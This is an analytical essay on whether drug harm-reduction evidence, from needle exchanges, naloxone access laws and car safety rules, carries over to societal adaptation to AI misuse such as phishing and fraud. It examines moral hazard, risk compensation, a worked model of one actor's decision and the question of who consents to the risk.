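# Where the drug harm-reduction analogy breaks down for societal adaptation to dangerous AI

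## Harm reduction, adaptation to AI and the argument that links them

Harm reduction is an approach to drug policy that reduces the damage from drug use without requiring people to stop. It took shape in the 1980s, when HIV was spreading among people who shared needles. Researchers writing for Brookings (2024), a US think tank, describe it as both a set of strategies and a philosophy of meeting people "where they are". Societal adaptation to AI, a newer idea, means changing society so that an AI capability that has already spread does less expected harm. Both ideas face the objection that protecting people from the consequences of a dangerous activity will encourage more of it. Drug researchers have tested that objection since at least the early 1990s, so their results are a natural starting point for assessing it when someone raises it against adaptation. Whether those results apply to AI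 depends on how similar the two policies are in what they do.

### Clean needles, naloxone and prohibition

Needle exchange programmes, which Americans often call syringe services programmes, give sterile needles and syringes to people who inject drugs and dispose of used ones. Shared needles can transmit HIV and hepatitis C, and using a sterile needle removes that route of infection without changing the drug, the dose or the habit. Fernandes, Cary and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs*, describe programmes that operate from fixed sites, pharmacies, dispensing machines and vans, and often provide health advice. According to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Syringe Services Programs Fact Sheet* (2026), fewer than 60 percent of Americans who inject drugs reported taking part in one.

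Naloxone is used later, after someone has overdosed. An opioid overdose slows breathing, sometimes fatally. Naloxone reverses the overdose, usually within two or three minutes, by competing with opioids for the same receptors in the nervous system. US regulators approved it in 1971, but for decades it came as an injection, and mostly medical staff, first responders and trained bystanders used it. *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024) describes two changes that made it easier for ordinary people to get and use. States passed laws letting pharmacists dispense it without an individual prescription, and in early 2016 a nasal spray called Narcan, which needs no training, came onto the market.

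Restriction works on the activity itself. In drug policy it means limits on supply and use, such as bans on possession, policing of dealers and caps on what doctors may prescribe. It can collide with harm reduction, because many American laws treat needles as illegal drug paraphernalia: Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, lists 15 states where exchanges were still illegal in 2017. Governments can also run both at once. Switzerland adopted a drug policy in 1991 with four pillars, namely prevention, treatment, law enforcement and harm reduction. The harm-reduction pillar includes supervised rooms where people take drugs they have brought with them, the subject of a study by Armendariz (2026), in *Do Drug Consumption Rooms Reduce Drug-Related Hospitalizations?*

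### Societal adaptation to AI

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as lowering the harm that society can expect "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". Diffusion here means the spread of a capability to users, so the definition treats which capabilities exist and who has them as fixed. They use the term capability-modifying interventions for measures that change either of these, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, releasing it in stages, or keeping it on company servers instead of publishing it. Restriction, as applied to AI, means limiting which capabilities developers build and who gets access to them.

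Their case for adaptation starts from the weaknesses of relying on those measures alone. The cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. They cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million in computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and an offer from another company two years later to match its performance for a tenth of the price. As costs fall, more and smaller groups can build a given capability, until overseeing all of them becomes impractical and undesirable. Safeguards also fail, and small teams with access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, can cheaply remove them. Restrictions also affect legitimate users. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and medical researchers.

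Their framework traces harm through five steps. Someone develops a capability; it diffuses; someone uses it in a way that could do harm, deliberately or by accident; the use causes an initial harm; and the initial harm has a wider impact. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal messages a particular person, posing as someone trustworthy, to trick them into giving up access to a system. In the *use* step, a criminal automates these messages with a general-purpose model. The *initial harm* occurs when a message works and the criminal gets into a company's sensitive files. If the company makes weapons and the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, the *impact* may include deaths, because that state can now copy the weapons or exploit their flaws.

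Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, which act before the use, before the initial harm and before the impact respectively. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile. Companies can keep their staff's names and contact details out of criminals' reach, and states can threaten credible punishment. Defence lowers the chance that the messages succeed once they are sent, through staff training, warnings on suspicious emails and tight limits on who may open the most sensitive files. Remedy limits what follows once the criminal has got in. For instance, the company might have planted misleading documents among the real ones. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, instead uses the example of a financial scam, where the remedy is insurance or compensation for the victims.

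Bernardi and colleagues cite as precedents climate policy, where governments adapt to warming as well as cutting emissions, and the long fall in pedestrian collisions and smoking in the United Kingdom. They do not compare adaptation with drug policy, so anyone who answers the encouragement objection with evidence about needle programmes is adding that comparison themselves.

Two parts of their framework, defence and remedy, fit the drug case well. A clean needle is a defence because it prevents infection without preventing the injection, and naloxone is a remedy. Avoidance fits less well. Harm reduction makes drug use safer or cheaper for the user, whereas avoidance makes AI misuse harder or riskier for the person attempting it, which is closer to the law-enforcement pillar of Swiss drug policy. A credible threat of prison, for example, is unlikely to encourage phishing. If adaptation encourages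 misuse at all, it is more likely to do so through defence and remedy.

### The argument by analogy

Someone who favours adaptation, and who hears that it will encourage dangerous AI, can reply as follows:

1. Harm reduction lowers the harm done by each use of drugs.
2. It has not raised drug use enough to cancel that gain.
3. Societal adaptation to AI is similar to harm reduction in the respects that matter.
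4. So societal adaptation will not encourage dangerous AI.

The conclusion is too strong as it stands. Packham sets out the standard economic model, in which the total harm from drugs equals the number of users multiplied by the average harm to each. A programme can raise the number of users and still lower total harm if the average falls enough. At most, the drug record could establish the weaker but still useful claim that adaptation will not encourage dangerous AI so much that the benefits of adaptation disappear.

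A critic can build the opposite argument out of the same comparison:

1. Harm reduction makes drug use less dangerous to the user, and people do more of a thing when it becomes less dangerous.
2. In some places the extra drug use has wiped out the gain, or even raised the number of deaths.
3. Societal adaptation to AI is similar to harm reduction in the respects that matter.
4. So societal adaptation will encourage dangerous AI, and may leave society worse off.

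The advocate and the critic disagree about the drug evidence, but both assume that adaptation to AI resembles harm reduction. If it does not, the drug evidence supports neither the advocate's reassurance nor the critic's warning, and further drug studies will not help either of them.

The critic can also object to the definition of adaptation, which holds diffusion fixed. That is a sensible way to describe what a spam filter does, but it leaves out the disputed question of whether diffusion stays fixed once society has better spam filters. Bernardi and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does, since one merit they see in adaptation is that it would allow more open release of models at an acceptable level of harm.

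Few writings about AI explicitly use harm-reduction reasoning, and the two clearest examples have a different purpose. The post *AI Security is Harm Reduction* begins with AIDS activists in Philadelphia in the early 1990s, who handed out clean needles around a long-standing drug corner, faced arrests under the paraphernalia laws, and won an exemption after a legal fight that still stands. Its author disapproves of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, but expects developers to pursue it regardless and concludes that it might as well be secure. The post acknowledges the standard complaint that such work implicitly condones the activity. But by describing the activity as "going to happen anyway", it assumes, without considering the question, that better security would not lead developers to go faster.

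The other example is a magazine essay, Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), which contrasts harm reduction with refusal. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects barred its members from designing spaces for execution or prolonged solitary confinement, despite the objection that less scrupulous architects would design worse ones. The essay describes a similar choice in AI, faced by Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT. Her team had hoped to improve the algorithms that recommend whether to release defendants before trial. After talking with community organisers, Barabas came to think that better algorithms would entrench an unjust system, and the team instead built a tool to measure the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty. The essay also leans towards refusing police facial recognition rather than making it more accurate.

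Both pieces are about complicity, specifically whether a person should help build something they think is wrong in order to make it less bad. That differs from the question of whether protection leads *other* people to take more risks. Little has been written comparing drugs and AI on that second question. The numbered arguments above are reconstructions of what each side could say, since neither Bernardi and colleagues nor these two pieces make them.

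### Has harm reduction increased drug use?

Reviews of needle exchange agree reasonably well about its effect on infection. Fernandes and colleagues examined 13 systematic reviews, covering 133 separate studies, and found less HIV and less risky injecting, with mixed results for hepatitis C. *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission* (Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos, 2024) surveyed 33 reviews of several kinds of programme. It estimated that needle exchange reduces the risk of HIV and hepatitis C by 10 to 40 percent and the sharing of equipment by about half. The quality of this work is poor. Tonin and colleagues rated most of the reviews they surveyed low or critically low, and Fernandes and colleagues judged only two of their 13 to have a low risk of bias.

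These findings mainly support the claim that harm per use falls. They are much weaker evidence about the amount of use, because a programme could halve needle sharing and still draw new people into injecting. The limited evidence on use is mildly reassuring. One meta-analysis in the Tonin overview pooled 31 observational studies with more than 50,000 participants and found that people who attended exchanges injected drugs somewhat less, with almost no difference in how often. Packham notes that earlier reviews found neither heavier use among existing users nor an increase in new users, but that those reviews relied on small samples and self-reports.

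Packham's own results suggest the opposite. Packham compared US counties where a syringe exchange opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2 percent after an exchange opened, but opioid deaths rose, most of all in rural and poor counties and in the years after fentanyl, an opioid up to 50 times as potent as heroin, reached the American market. Packham suggests several reasons why an exchange might add to drug use: free supplies make injecting cheaper, the site brings users into contact with one another, and it may draw users from nearby or lead them to expect leniency from the police.

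The extra deaths amount to about 0.5 percent of the national rise in opioid deaths over the period, which is small beside the epidemic but not trivial for a programme meant to save lives. The estimate also depends on the two groups of counties following the same trend beforehand, and a county may well open an exchange because injecting there is getting worse. If users moved in from neighbouring counties, local deaths would rise even though the country had no more users. McKenna criticises the finding in *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real-World Drug Environments*, but it remains the most serious evidence against needle exchange on this point.

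The best-known dispute is about naloxone. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) estimated the effects of naloxone access laws, which states passed at different times. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an outcome where a law has just taken effect with the change over the same months where it has not. The difference between the two changes is the law's estimated effect, provided that both places would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Doleac and Mukherjee focused on urban areas, used data through 2015, and controlled for other opioid laws and, where the data allowed, for police numbers. After the laws took effect, opioid-related emergency room visits rose by 15 percent, arrests for possession by 17 percent and opioid-related theft by 30 percent. Opioid deaths did not change on average, but they rose by 14 percent in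 the Midwest.

Doleac and Mukherjee proposed two explanations for these results. The first is moral hazard, which roughly means taking more risk because something else now absorbs part of the loss. Users who know that naloxone is at hand may take more opioids, or stronger ones, and some people may start who otherwise would not. The second involves no change in anyone's behaviour. People whom naloxone saves go on using drugs, so an effective antidote would itself lead to more users appearing in emergency rooms and police records. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that they cannot separate the two, so their figures for visits and theft do not measure how much naloxone increased risk-taking. The death count was stronger evidence of moral hazard, because deaths should have fallen if naloxone had merely kept people alive.

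Critics replied that a rise in emergency visits was to be expected. Greene, a health care writer, reported that anyone who receives naloxone is supposed to go to hospital afterwards, and that an expansion of public health insurance was increasing visits in the same years. Armendariz has since found a similar pattern in Switzerland, where fatal drug-related hospital cases fell by 35 percent near newly opened consumption rooms while admissions for narcotics poisoning rose by a comparable amount. This suggests that people who would have died were surviving and being admitted instead. A reviewer in the R Street Institute's *Reviewed Work* objected that the naloxone study followed each law for a year at most, too short a time for the people most at risk to hear of it. Doleac and Mukherjee reanalysed parts of their data and stood by their conclusions. The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone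 Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022), keeps the findings on emergency visits and theft but drops "moral hazard" from the title, and concludes that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction".

The most damaging criticism came from an attempt to reproduce the work. In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) found that nobody could verify the origin of the Google search data used to measure public interest in naloxone, that the dates of some laws were wrong, and that the statistical tests were invalid. When he corrected these faults and used a stricter design, the rise in emergency admissions disappeared. Alexeev told Filter, a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction, that the corrected estimate was "a very precise zero". He also reported that the hospital data were missing some quarters for 15 states.

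Peet and colleagues help explain why deaths failed to fall, which a null result for hospital admissions does not. They separated the years before Narcan nasal spray from the years after it. Before Narcan, laws that let pharmacists dispense naloxone directly added only 1.41 pharmacy claims per 100,000 residents, and deaths did not change. Once Narcan was available, the same states saw a further 9.20 claims per 100,000, deaths from non-synthetic opioids fell, and more people entered treatment. Doleac and Mukherjee's data stop at the end of 2015, just before these changes, so they may have found no fall in deaths simply because little naloxone had reached the people who needed it. However, pharmacy claims understate the supply because community groups were also handing out kits, and the figures for non-synthetic opioid deaths leave out fentanyl, which by then was the drug that mattered most.

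Other evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites population studies in which overdose deaths fell by 9 to 14 percent after naloxone access laws. In *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, a pilot study, researchers interviewed ten opioid users, who said they did not take more when naloxone was available and tended to be more careful, because the antidote brings on withdrawal. Ten people is a very small sample, but their explanation is plausible. However, *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found more deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine after naloxone laws. It found the same after some of the laws that restrict prescribing, and suggests that users had switched to illicit drugs, in which case restriction can backfire too.

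The claim that harm reduction has not raised drug use enough to cancel its benefits is therefore probably true of naloxone. It is also likely true of needle exchange, but this is less certain because Packham's result is still evidence against it. A defender of adaptation could reasonably accept the claim and then argue for the harder one, that adaptation to AI is similar to harm reduction in the relevant ways. Three differences put that in doubt.

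Drug use and AI differ in who bears the harm, who causes it and who controls supply. A person who injects heroin runs most of the risk of overdose personally, while much of the harm from a misused or badly built AI system falls on people who had no part in building or using it. A phisher intends to break in and can study the defences and change tactics, whereas drug users do not set out to overdose. Needle exchanges have no say in how much heroin reaches a city, and the sellers are many and mostly out of reach. The most capable AI models, however, come from a small number of developers, who choose whether, when and in what form to release them and can take into account how well society has prepared.

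## What moral hazard is and when it makes protection backfire

Doleac and Mukherjee put "moral hazard" in the title of their first naloxone paper, and a critic of societal adaptation would probably use the same phrase. The term comes from insurance, where it has a fairly precise meaning, but writers on risk now apply it to several other effects. Only some of these effects depend on how much of the harm falls on the person taking the risk, which is one of the ways AI differs from drugs. Anyone who argues about moral hazard in AI therefore needs to say first which effect they mean.

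### The insurance problem

Insurers would like to cover only events that their customers cannot influence, but such events are rare. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1963 article on medical care brought the subject into economics, gave the example of fire. Householders cannot fully control whether a fire breaks out, but carelessness makes one more likely, and arson is the extreme case. Medical bills similarly depend on the patient's choice of doctor and willingness to use medical services, as well as on the illness. Arrow described two partial checks. Coinsurance makes patients pay a fraction of each bill, and doctors who certify that a treatment is necessary act in effect as the insurer's agents, though not very reliable ones. He did not think the problem weakened the case for much wider insurance than existed at the time.

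Mark Pauly replied to Kenneth Arrow in 1968 that moral hazard did weaken the case for *complete* insurance, and Arrow conceded the point in print. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes Pauly's explanation that insured patients seek more care as a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior." One patient's extra treatment raises everybody's premiums slightly, and that patient pays only a tiny part of the increase. All the customers might prefer everyone to show restraint, but no single customer saves anything noticeable by showing it alone. The word "moral" is misleading, since the behaviour requires no dishonesty.

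Suppose a smoke alarm costs £100 and lowers a householder's expected fire losses by £300. An uninsured householder would buy it. If insurance covers 80 percent of any loss, the alarm saves the householder only £60, so they don't buy it, even though it lowers expected losses by three times its price. If insurance covers 50 percent, the alarm saves them £150, so they buy it. Moral hazard includes taking less care, as well as taking more risk, when someone else bears part of the loss. *The morals of moral hazard* distinguishes behaviour that makes a loss more likely, which economists call ex ante moral hazard, from behaviour after the loss, such as choosing a more expensive treatment than the illness needs. Disputes about protecting people from dangerous activities mostly concern the ex ante kind.

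### Other effects that go by the same name

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer for the person doing it, whether or not that person is insured. Fire insurance pays for a burnt house without reducing the damage from the fire, whereas better brakes reduce the expected damage from driving. Writers often merge risk compensation with moral hazard. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, a paper about detecting illness from people's use of search engines, treats the terms as synonyms. The R Street Institute reviewer of the naloxone study illustrated moral hazard with people who drive less cautiously in snow because their cars have all-wheel drive, which is risk compensation.

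The best-known study of risk compensation is about cars. In the mid to late 1960s, US regulators required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that these rules made accidents less dangerous for drivers, who then took more risks. By his estimate, total deaths did not fall. Robertson (1977), in a hostile review titled *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes Peltzman's proposed mechanism as the regulations saving occupants while more people outside the cars died.

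Later studies found a smaller effect. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no response from drivers. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some response, but the engineering gains were much larger. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), part of a report on safer tobacco products, reviews this literature and concludes that drivers do speed more in safer cars but that deaths still fall. In one analysis it cites, air bags cut road deaths by 13.8 to 26.1 percent, even though more pedestrians and cyclists died. The road evidence thus suggests that riskier driving cancels part of the benefit of safer cars (an offset) but does not increase total harm (a backfire). However, the added harm seems to have fallen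 on people outside the safer cars, which is a bad sign for AI, where so many of the likely victims are third parties.

Racing drivers gain much more from speed than commuters do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

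The survival effect, which Doleac and Mukherjee could not separate from moral hazard, is that people whom a protection saves carry on with the activity. If 2 percent of a group of 1,000 drug users die each year, an antidote that halves the death rate would leave about 904 alive after ten years instead of 817. A survey would find 11 percent more users, although nobody had taken up drugs or used them less carefully, and counting that increase as moral hazard would treat the antidote's success as a failure. Unless the survivors draw other people in, the survival effect cannot raise the number who have died by any given date.

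The message effect works through approval. The psychiatrist Robert DuPont, in *Harm reduction and decriminalization in the United States* (1996), argued that needle exchange and similar programmes undermine "the social signal of prohibition", which he considered vital to keeping young people from starting. A teenager could respond to that signal without ever expecting to need a clean needle, and would respond the same way if the needles protected nobody. The best evidence on this comes from sex education, where critics made the same complaint about handing out condoms in schools. The Institute of Medicine cites four studies that found little sign that this led more students to have sex. The studies could not have distinguished a message effect from risk compensation, but they found little sign of either.

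Finally, a government may treat one policy as a reason to cut back another. It might spend less on drug treatment once it has paid for naloxone, or ease limits on AI models once hospitals have stronger computer systems. This policy substitution can raise total harm even if users, drivers and criminals behave as before.

### What a response requires

Moral hazard and risk compensation occur only when a person notices the protection, the protection removes a loss they would otherwise have borne, and they gain something from taking more risk.

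Drivers' response to a safety measure seems to depend a good deal on whether they notice it. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans, quoted by the Institute of Medicine, found no measurable response to measures that drivers cannot see, or to measures that make a crash less deadly but not less likely. The Formula One study found the opposite on this last point, with drivers responding more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them. Both findings may be right for the drivers studied, since racing drivers know how their cars protect them and have good reason to think about crashing, while most motorists seldom think about either.

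One experiment suggests that people can respond without realising it. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016), Gamble and Walker fitted volunteers with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. They presented the helmet only as part of the apparatus, and the tasks involved no danger that a helmet could reduce. The helmet group still scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking. Gamble and Walker think the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. If so, the result fits neither moral hazard nor risk compensation, because no loss had become smaller. This is also a single study, and other psychologists have often struggled to reproduce this kind of unconscious influence, so it is a weak reason to drop the condition.

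Protection creates moral hazard only when it reduces a loss that the person taking the risk would have borne. Reliable backups reduce the damage that a break-in does to a company, but the criminal would not have borne that damage, so the backups don't make the break-in less risky for the criminal. They may affect the criminal in other ways, for instance by making a ransom harder to collect.

People respond to protection by taking more risk only when they gain something by it, which is why some respond and others do not. Speeding shortens a journey, so a motorist with better brakes can save time by driving faster. The Institute of Medicine suggests that a safer car might barely change how older drivers behave while sharply increasing speeding among younger ones. Someone who already does as much of an activity as they want has no reason to do more of it when it becomes safer.

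### Activity multiplied by harm per unit

Even a clear behavioural response need not cancel the benefit of protection. Robert MacCoun, who taught law, public policy and psychology at Berkeley, set out a framework for the question in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998). A society can try to reduce how many people engage in a risky behaviour, how much each of them does, or how much harm results when they do it. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, give a fuller version of the formula that Packham uses, with the amount each user takes as a separate factor:

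Total harm = average harm per dose × number of users × doses per user

Protection lowers the first factor and may raise the other two. The Institute of Medicine describes three ways it could raise them: people who would have stayed away start using, users who would have quit continue, and former users relapse. *Comments on "Rethinking America's Illegal Drug Policy"* (MacCoun, 2011) applies the formula to the legalisation debate, in which one side talks about more use and the other about less harm per use.

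Protection backfires only if use grows by a larger factor than harm per use falls. If a measure makes each use 10 percent less harmful, total harm stays the same when use grows by about 11 percent. If it makes each use half as harmful, use has to double to cancel the benefit, and most behavioural responses are much smaller than that.

MacCoun and Martin add that the product has to be summed over different types of harm, which means a smaller rise in use can cancel the benefit. Suppose infection accounts for 30 percent of the harm from injecting a drug and overdose for the rest. A programme that halves infections then lowers the average harm of an injection by only 15 percent, and an 18 percent rise in injecting would cancel the gain. This could explain why Packham found fewer HIV diagnoses and more overdose deaths in the same counties, since every extra injection still carries the full risk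 of overdose.

However, the formula only gives the increase in risk-taking that would make protection backfire. Whether people will take that much more risk depends on what was keeping them from taking it before.

### A model of one decision

The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. An actor chooses an amount r of a risky activity and gains 10r − r²/2 from it. The first small amount is worth 10 per unit, each further unit is worth a little less than the one before, and anything beyond 10 units is not worth having. Each unit causes harm h, so total harm is hr. The actor bears a share λ of this harm, between 0 and 1, and everyone else bears the rest.

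The actor keeps going until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs them. One more unit is worth 10 − r and costs them λh, so they choose

r = 10 − λh

With no harm to fear, the actor would choose the unrestrained level, 10. The table shows what happens when protection halves h. The actor's net gain is the value of the activity minus their own share of the harm.

| λ | Harm per unit (h) | Activity (r) | Total harm | Harm to others | Actor's net gain |
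|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 200 → 100 | 200 → 100 | 50 → 50 |
| 0.1 | 20 → 10 | 8 → 9 | 160 → 90 | 144 → 81 | 32 → 40.5 |
| 0.4 | 20 → 10 | 2 → 6 | 40 → 60 | 24 → 36 | 2 → 18 |
| 1 | 8 → 4 | 2 → 6 | 16 → 24 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 18 |

An actor with λ = 0 bears none of the harm and already does as much as they want. Protection doesn't lead them to do more, so halving the harm per unit halves the total. An actor with λ = 0.1 was holding back slightly and now holds back less. Total harm falls to 90, but it would have fallen to 80 if activity had stayed at 8. The increase in activity cancels one eighth of the expected benefit.

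At λ = 0.4, the protection backfires. Fear of the harm had kept activity down to 2, and halving the harm per unit of activity lets activity triple. Total harm is then 60, still well below the 100 that remains when the actor bears none of the harm. People who bear much of the harm they cause are the most likely to respond badly to protection, but they also do less damage to begin with because they bear so much of it.

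With λ = 1, total harm also rises, from 16 to 24, but nobody is worse off, because the actor bears all of it, chose the extra risk, and ends with a net gain of 18 instead of 2. More casualties are therefore not enough to show that a protection failed. The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price* makes a related point, that regulators should look for risks that people misjudge and risks they impose on others. Drug use doesn't quite reach λ = 1, though. MacCoun and Martin report an earlier attempt to sort nearly 50 kinds of drug-related harm by who suffers them, and none fell on users alone.

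The model also distinguishes moral hazard, which is a response to a fall in λ, from risk compensation, which is a response to a fall in h. If λ is 0.4 and h is 20, and someone offers to pay half of the actor's share instead of making the activity safer, λ drops to 0.2 and activity rises from 2 to 6, as before. But each unit still does 20 of harm, so total harm rises from 40 to 120, rather than to 60 as it did when h fell. A government that promised to cover the damage from AI models would lower developers' λ in this way, with no safety gain to offset the increase in activity. One that helped hospitals withstand attacks would lower h instead.

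To find what a response costs society, suppose protection lowers h by one small unit. Activity then rises by λ. The actor was already at the point where a further unit was worth only what it cost them, so the extra activity brings them almost no net gain, but each extra unit imposes harm of (1 − λ)h on other people. The social loss from the response is therefore

λ(1 − λ)h

per unit cut in h. It is zero when λ is 0, because there is no response, and zero when λ is 1, because the response hurts nobody else. It arises only in between, and for a given h it is largest when the actor bears half the harm. Against it stands a direct benefit of r, since every existing unit of activity now does less damage. At λ = 0.1 and h = 20 the loss is 1.8 and the benefit 8. At λ = 0.4 they are 4.8 and 2, so a small improvement in safety makes society worse off.

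Over the whole halving at λ = 0.4, the actor gains 16 and other people lose 12, a small net gain of 4. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on who the actor is, because most people would count a motorist's shorter journey as a benefit but not a fraudster's takings.

Total harm is h(10 − λh), so a small cut in h raises it whenever λh is greater than 5, or equivalently, whenever r is below 5. Slightly better protection therefore backfires only if fear of the harm was holding activity below half its unrestrained level. Even then, a large enough cut in h reduces total harm. At λ = 0.4, halving h from 20 to 10 raises total harm from 40 to 60, cutting h to 5 brings the total back to 40, and cutting it below 5 leaves society with less harm than at the start.

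The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2010) reached a similar rule using a model in which people face the same risk but value the activity differently, and each takes part if the benefit to them exceeds the risk. If a majority already takes part, making the activity safer lowers total risk. If only a minority does, small improvements raise total risk by drawing in newcomers, and only large ones lower it. Pruss puts the turning point at 53 percent participation, but the distribution of benefits he specifies gives about 45 percent. The rule still roughly holds, but the same error has a larger effect on his estimate for low participation. He says that when 16 percent take part, a protection must make the activity 11 times safer before total risk falls, but on his stated assumptions, between four and five times is enough.

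Applying either rule means comparing how many people do something now with how many would do it if the danger disappeared. Few people use heroin, but most of the others have reasons besides infected needles to stay away. If clean needles would attract few newcomers, use is already close to what it would be without the risk of infection, so the protection is safe to offer.

### Relaxing the assumptions

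The model assumes that harm is proportional to activity, but many harms grow faster. If harm rises with the square of activity, the numbers change but backfire still begins at half the unrestrained level. How the actor's gain changes with activity matters more. If a given percentage change in the harm that the actor bears always produced a smaller percentage change in activity, protection would never backfire, however little activity was left. The halfway mark therefore depends on this model's assumptions and should not be treated as a measured threshold for real policies. In any model, protection backfires if activity grows by a larger factor than harm per unit shrinks.

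It also assumes a single actor. If nine people have λ = 0 and one has λ = 0.4, halving h from 20 to 10 cuts their combined harm from 1,840 to 960, even though the protection backfires for the tenth person. Critics can therefore err by citing only a real person or group that became more dangerous under a protection that worked well overall, and advocates can err by citing only the reassuring average when one group got worse.

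Full information is the least realistic assumption. If the actor with λ = 0.4 does not notice that h has been halved, activity stays at 2 and total harm falls to 20. If the actor wrongly believes that the danger is gone, activity jumps to 10 and total harm reaches 100. Believing in a protection that does not work is worse still, even for an actor who bears all the harm (λ = 1). If that actor thinks h has dropped from 8 to 4 when it has not changed, they triple their activity and turn a net gain of 2 into a loss of 6. *Harm Reduction* (Cawley and Dragone, 2023) mentions two drugs that caused this kind of error. Sellers marketed heroin as a safe, non-addictive alternative to morphine, and later marketed OxyContin as a safer alternative to older opioid painkillers.

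Cawley and Dragone's own model also drops the assumption that the actor makes a single choice. It covers addictive substitutes, such as methadone for heroin or e-cigarettes for tobacco, and follows a user over time. A mildly addictive substitute reduces both use of the original drug and damage to health. A moderately addictive one reduces use of the original drug, but health gets worse because the user also takes a lot of the substitute. A highly addictive one increases use of the original drug and makes health worse. In some cases the user takes more of the original drug at first and quits it later, so a study that ended too soon would wrongly show the policy backfiring.

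## Who bears the harm and who agreed to the risk

When protection leads someone to take more risk, and that person bears all of the harm, nobody else is worse off. People who use drugs are closer to this position than people who misuse AI. They have also, at least in some sense, agreed to the danger, whereas a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster with a cloned voice has not. A critic of the drug analogy could put this as an argument:

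1. People who use drugs bear most of the risk themselves.
2. They consent to that risk.
3. So if protection leads them to take more risk, that is mainly their own affair.
4. The victims of AI-enabled fraud, hacking, sexual deepfakes or an engineered pathogen neither take part in the activity nor consent to its risk.
5. So if protection leads to more of these activities, the increase wrongs other people.

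If this argument is right, evidence that harm reduction raises drug use only slightly would do little to reassure anyone about AI. A slight rise in drug use mostly hurts people who chose to use drugs, whereas victims of AI-enabled fraud didn't choose the risk. The contrast is real but overstated, because the premises about drugs are only partly true and some uses of AI mainly endanger the user.

### What counts as consent

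A person consents to a risk if they know roughly how likely and how serious the harm is, could reasonably avoid it, and go ahead anyway. A third party is someone harmed by an activity who neither took part in it nor agreed to its risk. Fraud victims are third parties even though they usually send the money themselves, because they believe they are paying a supplier or helping a relative and cannot agree to a risk they don't know about. Someone who posts a holiday photo accepts that strangers may see it, but does not thereby accept that a classmate may turn it into a sexual deepfake.

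Lack of consent does not by itself make it wrong to put someone at risk. People who drive to work slightly endanger every pedestrian on their route without asking permission. Most people think this is acceptable because the risk to each pedestrian is small, pedestrians also benefit from living in a society with cars, and drivers have to take reasonable care and pay for the damage they do. A company that releases a useful AI model can offer a similar defence, and its strength depends on the size of the risk and the care the company took. A fraudster has no such defence, so the fifth step of the argument is clearly true of attackers but needs further support for developers.

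### How private is drug use?

*The Ethics of Harm Reduction* (Kleinig, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of harm that harm-reduction policies may aim to reduce: harm to the person doing the activity, harm to others, and costs to society, such as lost work and medical treatment. The first premise covers only harm to the user. But a parent's addiction can ruin a childhood, users sometimes steal from their neighbours, and HIV from a shared needle can pass to a sexual partner who has never injected drugs.

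Governments have paid for needle exchange partly because of these wider effects. Kleinig wondered why an Australian government with little sympathy for drug users was funding needle programmes, and found the answer in a 2002 report for its health department. The report compared the cost of handing out needles with the cost of treating AIDS and hepatitis C, and concluded that the programmes were good value. Kleinig found this reasoning disturbing because it was about taxpayers' money and not the suffering of people who inject drugs. It also led the government to fund the prevention of expensive infections and not other services that users needed. But the report's success shows that needle exchange was never provided purely for the sake of people who had accepted a risk.

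The second premise, that users consent, is doubtful when users lack knowledge or choice. Someone who buys heroin that a dealer has mixed with fentanyl does not know what they are injecting. Someone with a severe addiction may know what they are injecting and still be unable to stop without suffering more than they could reasonably bear. Kleinig asks whether dependency disqualifies people from a say in the policies that affect them, or makes it more important to include them, and leaves the question open. Addiction need not remove every choice, since a person who cannot give up heroin can still choose a clean needle over a used one or decide not to inject alone.

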